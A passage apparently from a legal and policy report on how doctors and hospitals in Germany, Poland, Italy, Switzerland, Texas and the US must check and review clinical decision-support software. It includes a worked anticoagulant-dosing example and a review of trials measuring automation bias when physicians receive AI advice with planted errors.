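Most of the duties therefore fall on the hospital. It may assign a device only to people who have the necessary training or experience and have been instructed in its use. They need new instruction after any software update that makes more than minor changes to how the device is used. The Kompetenzzentrum Hygiene und Medizinprodukte, an advice centre run by the associations of German statutory health insurance doctors, explains in *Übersicht der neuen Medizinprodukte-Betreiberverordnung (MPBetreibV)* (2025) that an update can alter input fields, warnings or control algorithms, and that users should learn of this in training, not while treating a patient.

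The hospital must also install safety-relevant updates and, after maintenance, test any essential functions that the work could have impaired. It may connect devices only if they are suitable for use together. A program that passed every test on its own may therefore need to be checked again when the hospital links it to a new laboratory system. A facility with more than 20 staff must appoint a device safety officer, who handles risk reports from manufacturers and authorities and coordinates corrections.

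Since 1 August 2025, section 17 has set stricter rules for software in the higher risk classes, where a malfunction could lead to death, serious harm or surgery. The hospital may not start using such software until the manufacturer, or someone it authorises, has checked the installation and instructed a person the hospital names. As Kompetenzzentrum Hygiene und Medizinprodukte explains, the installation check can be remote and the instruction can be a film. At least every two years, a qualified person must check the software's IT security and record the date and result. Health apps that doctors prescribe to patients are exempt from the installation check and the instruction.

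These checks establish that the right software is properly installed and secure against attack, but they do not measure how often its output is correct. The ordinance is stricter about some much simpler instruments. Audiometers, which test hearing, must have their measurements checked every year, and nobody may use one whose error exceeds the permitted margin. The ordinance requires no equivalent check for decision support software, so a program could pass its security check every two years while missing more melanomas each time.

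The division between operator and user also assumes a hospital setting. A family doctor who uses a skin app in their own practice is both, and so has to organise the installation, updates and staff instruction as well as use the app properly. A hospital doctor who brings in their own device also counts as its operator, and so cannot blame the hospital's purchasing department for a poor choice.

### Whether the German and Polish rules conflict

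Section 4(6) of the ordinance requires users to make sure that a device works and is in proper condition before they use it. They must also follow the instructions for use and the safety information. Taken literally, this contradicts the Polish rule.

In practice the German and Polish rules are much closer, because the check before use in Germany is usually a visual inspection. A nurse looks for a cracked case, a damaged cable or an error light on an infusion pump, but does not measure how fast the fluid flows. The Polish rule does not require that measurement either, and it forbids using a pump whose error light is on, because the light is a warning sign.

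For software, the visual inspection means looking at the screen when the program opens. The clinician can see whether the program has started normally, whether it shows a lost connection message, and whether the right patient's record is open. A doctor who ignored a message that the drug database was unavailable would be no better off in Poland than in Germany.

The rules could still lead to different results if a fault is visible only to somebody who looks for it. Suppose an update fails and a dosing program falls back on a drug database from two years ago. The database's date appears in small grey type at the bottom of the window. A German patient's lawyer could argue that the required check before use included a glance at the date. A Polish doctor could reply that nothing suggested a fault and that limited trust made it unnecessary to search for one. The German doctor could also dispute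 the lawyer's claim, because the ordinance does not define how thorough the user's check has to be.

The compulsory swab counts that Boratyńska describes suggest a way to reconcile the two. Checking the database date takes even less effort than counting swabs, so it could be compulsory in both countries if the hospital has shown its doctors where to look. Running a test patient through the program before every prescription would take far more time and would rarely reveal a problem.

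The rules also have different legal effects. The ordinance regulates how people operate medical devices, while the Polish principle limits liability for criminal negligence. A German doctor who skips the check breaks the ordinance, but is guilty of homicide or bodily harm only if the omission contributed to the patient's death or injury. If looking at the screen could not have revealed a fault in the program, skipping the check made no difference to the patient.

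German civil law gives hospitals a further reason to check and keep records. Under section 630h(1) of the Civil Code, a court presumes a treatment error if a patient is injured by a risk that the provider could fully control. Eichelberger explains that medical equipment generally falls under this rule, so the provider has to prove proper maintenance, checks and instruction. He doubts that the rule fits autonomous systems, because nobody fully controls what such a system does based on its own learning. If he is right, a hospital would have to account for an outdated database, but the presumption might not apply when a correctly installed model gives a wrong answer.

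### How well doctors must understand their machines

On 11 October 1977 the German Federal Court of Justice decided a case about an anaesthesia machine (VI ZR 110/75). German lawyers cite the judgment for the rule that doctors must familiarise themselves with how their equipment works, as far as one can reasonably expect of a person open to science and technology. This duty applies above all to machines on which a patient's life depends. Under this rule, doctors need not know every technical detail, because medicine has become too technical for that.

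An anaesthetist, for example, should know what the machine does when the oxygen supply fails, but does not need to be able to build a valve. A paediatrician who uses Isabel should understand that a finding nobody entered cannot affect the result. The rule is harder to apply to an opaque system such as the program that sorts mammograms. Since the rule requires only what is possible and reasonable, a radiologist could probably satisfy it by knowing what images the designers trained the program on, what it is for, and where it tends to go wrong.

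Walburga van Hövell, a medical lawyer in Bonn, derives a similar duty from German doctors' obligation to continue their education. In *Künstliche Intelligenz trifft Medical Device Regulation*, van Hövell (2026) writes that doctors must keep learning about the function, limits and risks of the AI systems they use. Eichelberger allows doctors to delegate the maintenance and monitoring of a device, for instance to medical technicians. But doctors cannot delegate knowledge of the device, because they may have to decide alone at night whether a result makes sense.

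Hospitals do not always provide the instruction on devices that the law requires. The German patient safety alliance APS (2024), drawing on studies and its own experts' experience, reports that it is sometimes missing or careless, and blames staff shortages and time pressure, among other things. A hospital that installs a program without teaching anyone to use it makes an organisational error. But APS also stresses that users themselves must acquire the necessary knowledge before they use a device. A doctor who knows that they do not understand a program cannot try it out on a patient and then blame the hospital.

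### The AI Act's duties for deployers

Under the EU AI Act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. Van Hövell counts doctors who use AI professionally as deployers. This is clearly right for a family doctor who runs their own practice. But an employed hospital doctor works under the hospital's authority, so the hospital seems to be the deployer.

Article 26 lists the deployer's duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. The hospital must take measures to ensure that staff use the system according to its instructions. It must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. It must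 also monitor the system's operation, keep its automatically generated logs and, in some circumstances, suspend use and report problems.

The monitoring duty is the most important addition to the German ordinance. An installation check covers only one moment, whereas monitoring can show how the system performs on the hospital's own patients over months. The duty on input data is also useful, because a good program can give bad answers if the hospital feeds it unsuitable data. Suppose the maker of an image-reading program specifies scans of a certain resolution, but the hospital's archive compresses every scan to save space. The radiologists may never see the compressed copies that the program receives, so the hospital has to make sure they are good enough.

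These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2027 as the start date for high-risk systems covered by EU product laws, including the law on medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission published in November 2025, proposed a start date of 2 August 2028 at the latest. With either date, a German hospital that uses an approved diagnostic program in December 2026 must follow the ordinance but is not yet bound by Article 26 for that device.

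Another Commission proposal, the *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2025), published on 16 December, could matter more than the delay. It would simplify the rules on medical devices and move the device laws to a different section of the AI Act's first annex, where most of the Act's requirements, including Article 26, do not apply directly. Hospitals would then have to look mainly to device law for their duties.

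Article 4 imposes a separate duty on staff competence in AI, which began to apply in February 2025 and is not confined to high-risk systems. Van Hövell noted in June 2026 that the Digital Omnibus might weaken this duty. She also points out that the Act has no liability rules for deployers, so whether an injured patient receives compensation depends on ordinary medical liability law. The Act could still affect the result, because German law grants damages for the breach of a statute that protects the injured person, and Van Hövell lists the Act's rules on high-risk systems among the provisions that might qualify.

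### What a functional check can cover

The version is the easiest thing to check. The hospital should know which version of the program it validated, and the clinician should be able to see which one is running. Some systems also let staff check individual rules. Sitarz and Sitarz describe a format for rule-based decision support in which each rule carries a record of who wrote it, when it was last changed and whether anyone has validated it. The format also covers the rule's clinical purpose, the data it needs and the events that trigger it. If a rule about penicillin allergy stops working after an update, the pharmacist can find out who changed it and when. A neural network has no separate rules, so the hospital has to rely on the version number and tests.

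Checking the inputs means confirming that the data are complete, recent and in the right units. A dosing program might use a kidney test result from three days ago because today's has not arrived from the laboratory. An empty allergy field may mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. If one system sends a 20-kilogram child's weight in pounds, as about 44, and another reads that number as kilograms, the child may receive more than twice the proper dose. The hospital can test the connection between the systems when it installs them, but only somebody who has seen the child is likely to notice that 44 kilograms cannot be right.

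The clinician must also check whether the patient fits the program's intended purpose. For example, a program that looks for fractures on X-rays of adult wrists may be unsuitable for a nine-year-old even when it works properly, because the growth plates near the ends of a child's bones appear as dark lines that can resemble fractures. Testing the program on Monday morning cannot show whether it suits every patient who comes in that week. Limited trust does not cover use outside the intended purpose, so the Polish rule does not relax this check either.

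To test the program with a known case, the hospital stores an invented patient with a clear diagnosis, runs the program on this record after each update and compares the result with the earlier one. This is a good way to detect a failed connection or a missing part of the database. The test takes a few minutes, and a technician can do it for all the doctors at once.

One test case is weak evidence of overall accuracy, though. Suppose a bad update reduces a program's accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent by making it fail 10 of every 95 cases it used to get right. If the hospital had picked one of those 95 cases at random as its test, the program would still pass about nine times in ten. With 20 cases picked this way, its chance of passing them all would be about 11 per cent. To test updates, a hospital therefore needs a varied collection of cases, preferably including the rare diseases and complicated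 patients for which it bought the program.

Even a large collection of stored test patients cannot reveal dataset shift, which is a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes a model less accurate than it was when tested. Suppose a hospital uses a program to predict kidney failure, and a neighbouring hospital closes and sends over its much older patients. The unchanged program will give the same correct answers about the stored patients every morning, but its predictions for the new patients may be less accurate.

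To discover that a program's error rate has risen, somebody has to compare its predictions with what later happened to real patients. One doctor would find the rise difficult to detect even if every error eventually came to light. If the error rate rose from 5 to 10 per cent and the doctor used the program for 20 patients a month, the average would rise from one error a month to two, which could easily be mistaken for chance. A hospital that pooled the results of 50 such doctors would see about 100 errors a month instead of 50.

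## Reviewing each recommendation

A dosing program can recommend a harmful dose even if the hospital has validated it and tests it after every update. Suppose a 78-year-old woman enters hospital on Monday with a blood clot in her leg. She vomits and drinks very little, and by Wednesday morning her kidneys are working at less than half their earlier rate. The program recommends the standard dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing. This drug leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, so the standard dose could now build up in her blood and cause serious bleeding.

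Professional and legal rules agree that the doctor decides on the patient's dose, but they differ in what the doctor must do first. The lightest rules require only that a doctor make the decision, while the strictest require the doctor to work out an answer alone before looking at the software's.

### Keeping the final decision

Italy's AI law, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), treats AI in health care as a support for prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy. Under Article 7(5), the decision always rests with members of the medical profession, but the law prescribes no method for reaching it. The law also sets up a national AI platform to give doctors non-binding suggestions in everyday practice, without guidance on when to reject them.

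Article 7(6) requires checks of the systems, not of individual recommendations. The systems and their data must be reliable, and somebody must periodically verify and update them to minimise errors. FNOMCeO (2025), the national federation of Italian medical associations, explains Articles 7(5) and 7(6) in much the same terms. A duty to review outputs would more naturally come from ordinary medical liability law than from Article 7(5). One could argue that Article 7(5) implies such a duty because nobody really decides without looking, but Article 3(5) rules out new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU AI Act.

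Article 12 of Poland's Code of Medical Ethics similarly lets a doctor use AI in diagnosis, treatment or prevention on four conditions. The doctor must tell the patient, obtain informed consent, use only algorithms that are approved for medical use and have the appropriate certificates, and always make the final decision. The commentary by the Polish medical chamber, the Naczelna Izba Lekarska, deals almost entirely with information and consent. The chamber considers consent necessary when an algorithm plays a key part in the service, for instance by producing a diagnostic result that may influence the patient with little or no further involvement by a doctor. The doctor does not need consent when the software only assists, for example by improving an image.

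This example fits badly with the fourth condition. If a result can reach the patient with hardly any involvement from a doctor, it is unclear in what sense the doctor has taken the final decision. The chamber does not explain how much thought the decision requires. On a literal reading, a doctor could satisfy Article 12 by telling the woman about the program, obtaining her consent and approving the standard dose without opening her kidney results, while still neglecting the ordinary duty of care.

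Sitarz and Sitarz hoped that medical experts would write a precise rule on verifying software's proposals, but Article 12 is not that rule. Koalicja AI w Zdrowiu, a coalition of technology companies, drug companies and health care providers, came a little closer in its white paper *Stosowanie sztucznej inteligencji przy udzielaniu świadczeń zdrowotnych* (2022). It told clinicians to check whether a particular tool can be used successfully for the patient, purpose and health problem at hand. The coalition also listed the standard for doctors who use AI among the practical problems that still needed public discussion.

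Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. A doctor may have all these abilities without using them on a given day.

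The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such requirement for a diagnosis or a dose. For AI medical devices, Article 14 is subject to the same delay and proposed changes as Article 26.

### Giving reasons and reviewing records

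Writing for the Swiss Medical Association in *KI-basierte Entscheidungsunterstützung*, Hostettler and Kraft (2025) accept AI as support and inspiration, but hold that doctors are responsible for their medical decisions and must also be able to justify them. They would allow only systems that are approved as medical devices and that evidence has shown to be safe and effective, and they expect users to understand how these systems work.

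A duty to justify the decision is more demanding than it looks. A doctor who must explain why this woman received the standard dose has to mention her kidneys, and cannot do that honestly without having looked at the results. For a healthy 40-year-old, "a validated program recommended it and nothing about the patient was unusual" might be a good justification, but even that requires the doctor to have noticed that nothing was unusual.

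The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, which include recommending treatment based on the patient's record. Practitioners must review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also stay within the scope of their licence, obey any other legal restrictions on using AI this way, and tell patients that they use it.

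The bill introduced in the Texas Legislature was stricter and would have required practitioners to review all information obtained through AI to ensure its accuracy. A later version, according to a legislative analysis, required a review of AI-created records to ensure that the data were accurate and properly managed. The present wording came from a House amendment.

Suppose the program writes a note for the woman with the clot, giving her age, her weight, Monday's kidney result with its date, and the dose it recommends. Every entry is true, so the note may pass as a record, but the dose is wrong. The original wording would plainly have covered the dose. Under the final wording, a lawyer would have to argue that a proper medical record cannot leave out Wednesday's result. But the original duty would have been impossible to fulfil in some cases, because nobody can ensure the accuracy of, for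 example, a prediction that a patient will develop heart failure within five years.

A violation of the Texas duty can cost a practitioner up to $5,000 if it is negligent and up to $25,000 if it is knowing. The licensing agency may also discipline a practitioner who breaks the law three or more times.

### Checking plausibility

German doctors have a more definite duty. The German Medical Association's ethics commission (Zentrale Ethikkommission bei der Bundesärztekammer) concluded in *Entscheidungsunterstützung ärztlicher Tätigkeit durch Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) that doctors must at least check automated recommendations for plausibility. It reasoned that learning systems find correlations, which people should not mistake for causes. For example, a program might learn that patients on a certain ward do well on the standard dose, when the reason is that most of them have healthy kidneys.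 Although the correlation would be real, following it could kill a patient with failing kidneys.

The commission wants doctors to check a recommendation more carefully the less they can follow how the system reached it. It also holds that doctors cannot delegate their oversight of the whole process of diagnosis and treatment. But it wants manufacturers, hospitals, regulators and medical societies to share the burden, and says they must make the systems trustworthy enough for doctors and patients to rely on.

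The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) confirmed the duty in *Von ärztlicher Kunst mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), which calls a plausibility check by a doctor imperative because present systems depend mainly on data. The association says these systems can solve common and fairly simple cases, but much of the difficulty in diagnosis lies in noticing rare combinations of findings and telling similar diseases apart. A program may class a borderline tumour as harmless or as a different disease. The association therefore wants medical training to preserve enough knowledge and skill independent of AI for doctors to judge whether a recommendation is plausible.

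Neither text defines plausibility. In ordinary use, a recommendation is plausible if it fits what the doctor already knows, so a plausible recommendation can still be wrong. The standard dose for a 60-kilogram woman with a clot is plausible to someone who knows only her weight and diagnosis, until that person sees Wednesday's kidney result. The usefulness of the check therefore depends mostly on which facts the doctor compares with the recommendation, and glancing at the dose alone would do little.

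The check can also matter under data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions significantly affect them. The Zentrale Ethikkommission considers that this right does not apply when a human decision intervenes, for instance because a doctor has checked whether the result is plausible and correct in the individual case. A doctor who approves every recommendation without reading it would have trouble relying on that argument.

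### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, a 2016 statute excludes decision support software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a professional. Finally, its maker must intend it to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

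The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria in non-binding guidance. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The agency issued a replacement on 6 January 2026 and another on 29 January. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that makers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data they used and how well it performed in validation. For each patient, the software should show relevant facts and gaps, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

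If a dosing program followed this advice, the doctor would see that it had used Monday's kidney result, and might see a warning that the value was two days old. This advice is the most concrete description in these rules of what a reviewer needs. But the test only requires the maker to make review possible, so a program can pass even if most doctors never open the explanation screen.

The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendations. The agency would exempt a program that predicts a patient's general risk of heart disease, if it meets the other criteria, but not one that predicts a cardiac event in the next 24 hours. The National Law Review noted that "time-critical" in the 6 January version could cover many situations in health care.

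Under this arrangement, approval and review partly substitute for each other. Software may avoid device regulation if a doctor can readily review it, but not if it leaves no time for review. An American doctor who uses an exempt program therefore has no device approval as evidence that it works, so the doctor's own review matters more. The German commission would require both certification and a closer check for an opaque system. The German view seems right for an individual patient, because a regulator can't know the details of her case, such as that she stopped drinking on Tuesday.

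The German view has its own difficulty, because it requires the most careful check where the doctor has the least to examine. The doctor can still compare the system's answer with other evidence, such as a second test, a published dosing table or the patient's response to treatment. If no such evidence exists, as with some long-range risk predictions, the doctor can do little to check more carefully, and it may be sensible to give the prediction less weight.

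### Doing the work again

German law requires more than a plausibility check for one kind of examination, the CT scan for early detection of lung cancer. The Bundesärztekammer cites section 5 of the ordinance on this screening, under which a doctor must read the scan first without software and then again with computer-assisted detection. The doctor therefore forms an opinion before the program can influence it, and the program may still mark a spot that the doctor overlooked.

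Used this way, the software saves no reading time. Filar's argument that constant verification would paralyse treatment applies fully here, because a hospital that repeated all the work its software did would have little reason to buy it, except to catch what its doctors miss. In screening, that reason is good enough, because most people who attend feel well, a missed cancer may go unnoticed for a long time, and the doctor is trained to do the whole task alone.

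Elsewhere, the work of checking a recommendation varies widely. A doctor can recalculate a dose in about a minute. Rereading a mammogram takes as long as the first reading, and no doctor could repeat a risk calculation that combines thousands of genetic variants. Even when doctor and software agree, both may be wrong, as the Zentrale Ethikkommission points out. How often any kind of review catches mistakes is a separate, empirical question.

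### What calls for a closer look

None of these rules contains a complete scale for how thorough a review should be, but together they include most of what such a scale would need. The severity of the possible harm matters most. Suppose one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, and a five-minute review catches half of the errors. Doctors would then spend 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, for each error they caught. That much time would be easy to justify for preventing a fatal chemotherapy overdose, but hard to justify for preventing a week's use of the wrong skin cream.

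Recommendations that could cause irreversible harm deserve more careful review than those whose harm can be corrected. The Zentrale Ethikkommission describes a case in which a program predicts that a cancer patient will do poorly, so the doctors give up on a cure and provide only palliative care. The patient dies, which appears to confirm the prediction, but the doctors cannot learn whether curative treatment would have proved it wrong. Accepting every alarm is also unsafe, and the commission warns of invasive tests and treatment for diseases that would probably never have appeared.

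A doctor with 30 seconds to decide cannot carry out a ten-minute review, and it would be unfair to demand one. But the FDA notes that automation bias increases under urgency, so a doctor in a hurry is also more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. The best answer is to decide in advance what to check. A hospital that uses a program for emergency drug doses can agree with its staff on two or three facts to confirm each time, perhaps the patient's weight, allergies and latest kidney result.

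Recommendations for unusual patients need closer review, even when the software is used for its intended purpose. The program may cover all adults, but its developers may have tested it on few people over 90, few with one kidney and hardly any with both. The Bundesärztekammer thinks developers should explain which combinations of inputs make a reliable answer impossible and which medically relevant facts the model leaves out. With that information, doctors could focus their review on the patients for whom the program is weakest.

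Opacity is a more debatable reason for diligence. It removes one way of catching a mistake. A transparent dosing program displays the kidney result it used, and a doctor may notice that the date is wrong. If an opaque program gives only the dose, the doctor has to find the mistake some other way. But opacity does not in itself make a recommendation more likely to be wrong, and an opaque program with excellent results in similar patients may deserve more confidence than a transparent one with mediocre results.

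A conflict with clinical findings is different, because the recommendation has already failed the plausibility check. Before accepting it, the doctor must find out whether the software or the doctor is wrong, or ask someone who can. This applies even if the harm would be mild and the program has an excellent record. The doctor does not have to reject the recommendation outright, because software sometimes disagrees with a doctor who has missed something, and catching such oversights is one of the reasons for using it.

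### The dose on Wednesday morning

The woman with the clot weighs 60 kilograms. Suppose the standard dose of her drug is 60 milligrams twice a day, and the manufacturer's instructions are to reduce this to once a day if her creatinine clearance is below 30 millilitres per minute. Creatinine is a waste product from muscle, and its clearance measures how well the kidneys filter the blood. Her next dose is due in two hours, so the doctor has time for a proper check.

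The doctor starts with the data behind the recommendation. The program used Monday's creatinine level of 0.8 milligrams per decilitre, but the laboratory reported 1.9 this morning. Her age and weight are correct. A common formula for estimating clearance, the Cockcroft-Gault equation, shows how much the new result matters:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

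Monday's value gives about 55 millilitres per minute and Wednesday's gives about 23. The program's recommendation was therefore right for the patient's condition on Monday, but the patient is now below the limit of 30, where the manufacturer specifies half the daily dose.

Next, the doctor asks whether the new result is believable. A laboratory can mix up samples, so a sudden rise in creatinine might come from another patient's blood. But this woman has been vomiting, has drunk little and, according to the nurse, has passed hardly any urine since last night, all of which fits the result. If she had been eating, drinking and passing urine normally, the doctor would have had good reason to repeat the test before changing anything.

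The doctor must also consider whether the formula suits the patient's condition, because it assumes that creatinine is stable. After a sudden loss of kidney function, blood creatinine takes days to rise to its new level, so her true clearance may be well below 23. Entering the new result would correct the program's data but not solve this problem. The reduced dose might still be too high, so the doctor should call the pharmacist or a kidney specialist. They might choose another anticoagulant that depends less on the kidneys.

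The doctor now has ample reason to depart from the recommendation. A recent, credible result puts the patient outside an official dosing limit, and she faces a serious risk of bleeding. A general distrust of software would not have been enough, nor would a feeling that old people should get lower doses, because too little anticoagulant could let the clot grow or travel to her lungs, which can also be fatal. If her clearance had still been 55, the doctor would have needed a medical reason to halve the dose "to be safe".

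If the program had already used Wednesday's result and still recommended the standard dose, the doctor would have to find out why. The hospital might have set a different limit for patients with large clots, or the program might have applied the wrong rule. The pharmacist can probably find out which. If nobody can explain the recommendation before the dose is due, the manufacturer's instructions are the better guide, because the doctor can at least see how they apply to the patient.

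The doctor should then record what happened. Koalicja AI w Zdrowiu advises clinicians to note in the patient's record any result or suggestion from an AI system that matters to the patient's care. Here, the doctor could write in two lines that the program recommended 60 milligrams twice a day based on Monday's creatinine, and that the treatment was changed because of Wednesday's. The note would supply the justification that Hostettler and Kraft expect, and it would show the doctor on the next shift why the treatment differs from the program's recommendation. That doctor will have to check the patient's kidney function again. If fluids restore it by Friday, the standard dose may be right, and leaving her on the reduced one could let the clot grow.

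## How well clinicians catch wrong recommendations

The doctor treating the woman with the clot noticed that the program had used an old kidney result. Output review protects patients only if doctors notice such errors reasonably often. Researchers test this by giving clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong, usually on written or published cases so that no patient is harmed.

### Trials with planted errors

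*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference works. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which version each participant had seen, marked the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

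The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those whose advice contained the planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 20). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. Using the chatbot was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted it.

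The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than the average, because only half of the second group's cases contained an error. If the other three cases were unaffected, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on the flawed ones. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Hospitals also wouldn't knowingly use a program that is wrong half the time, and doctors might become suspicious of it sooner than of one that is wrong once a week.

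In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw the answer chosen by CORA and the passages it cited, and could then change their own. CORA combines a language model with a search of guidelines and textbooks. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

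In 48 of those decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of them, or about 65 per cent. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly four fifths. The study also had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some of the physicians who switched might have changed their minds anyway.

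The results were less favourable in a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and each estimate placed the sample above or below a 25 per cent threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. Harmful switches were no more frequent under time pressure (about 7 per cent of assessments with or without it), but the experts' estimates were less accurate.

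By contrast, a randomised trial of an AI model for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), found very little harm. Accuracy fell with AI in 32 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of these met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The model was wrong in only 120 observations, so those 12 cases are a tenth of its errors. That is a respectable result, but the low rate of harm was mostly due to the model's accuracy, since pathologists who accepted every answer from a model like this would still do well.

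Experiments with older kinds of AI had already shown that wrong recommendations can make clinicians less accurate. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience did worse on the images with wrong suggestions, though the most experienced were affected least. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that systematically biased AI models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. The later trials extend this finding to fluent written advice, to doctors with AI training, and to doctors who can choose whether to look at the advice.

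Clinicians may not know when software has misled them. A review of automation complacency by Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describes a 2023 crossover study in which AI improved clinicians' accuracy overall, but nearly half of the errors they made while using it were associated with automation bias. In interviews, all the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. A doctor's sincere assurance that they review every recommendation critically is therefore weak evidence that they do.

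### Explanations and citations

The American exemption for reviewable software rests on the assumption that professionals can judge a recommendation once they see its basis. The evidence for this is mixed. Jabbour and colleagues gave some clinicians visual explanations of what the biased models had done, but the explanations did not remove the harm, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models. The same paper cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

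CORA's citations had a similar effect. The physicians had to judge whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one passage supported the wrong answer. Apparent support also raised the rate at which they adopted good advice from 34 to 77 per cent. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question, and the physicians did not reliably distinguish such passages from those that contained it.

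The citations may not be to blame for all of this. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment that varies citation quality could settle the question.

The most favourable result for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked without a language model. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without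 the model. The other two formats did not clearly improve accuracy.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find errors, and their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with a list of diagnoses. When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list repeated the error in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, against about 30 per cent for those who saw the reasoning. But those who saw only a single diagnosis repeated it in 25 to 31 per cent of cases, so the reasoning seems to have added little or nothing to radiologists' ability to reject bad advice. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80 per cent of cases, against 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis), which accounts for some of the benefit. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage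 of the reasoning was no longer significant, although this also removed the cases in which the format could have made the most difference.

Researchers had recommended lists as a remedy for wrong recommendations. In a study of heart tracings described by Janhonen and colleagues, a wrong automated diagnosis made readers less accurate, and the researchers proposed showing several possible diagnoses instead of one. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete, so the radiologist doesn't consider a sixth. If so, a list would help when it contains the right answer and do harm when it doesn't.

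An explanation probably helps most when it gives the doctor a fact, such as the date of the kidney result, to check against a source outside the program. A fluent paragraph on why standard doses suit patients with clots would add reading without giving the doctor anything to compare with the patient.

### Warnings, training and a first opinion

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning display in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and a score for each recommendation, marked red, amber or green. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice (confidence interval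 1.4 to 13.9).

This trial is the best evidence here that anything helps. The score for each case was the average of ratings by three language models from different families, so it was closer to a second opinion than to a confidence score. The trial therefore doesn't show that a program can warn of its own mistakes, and a hospital would have to pay for the other models and maintain them. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show how much the general accuracy figure contributed, if anything. A green light on a wrong recommendation could also mislead doctors, as CORA's citations seem to have done.

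Training alone has not solved the problem. All the physicians in Qazi's first trial had practised evaluating AI output, and the planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat. A hospital should teach its staff to use a program, but it can't assume that trained staff will catch most errors.

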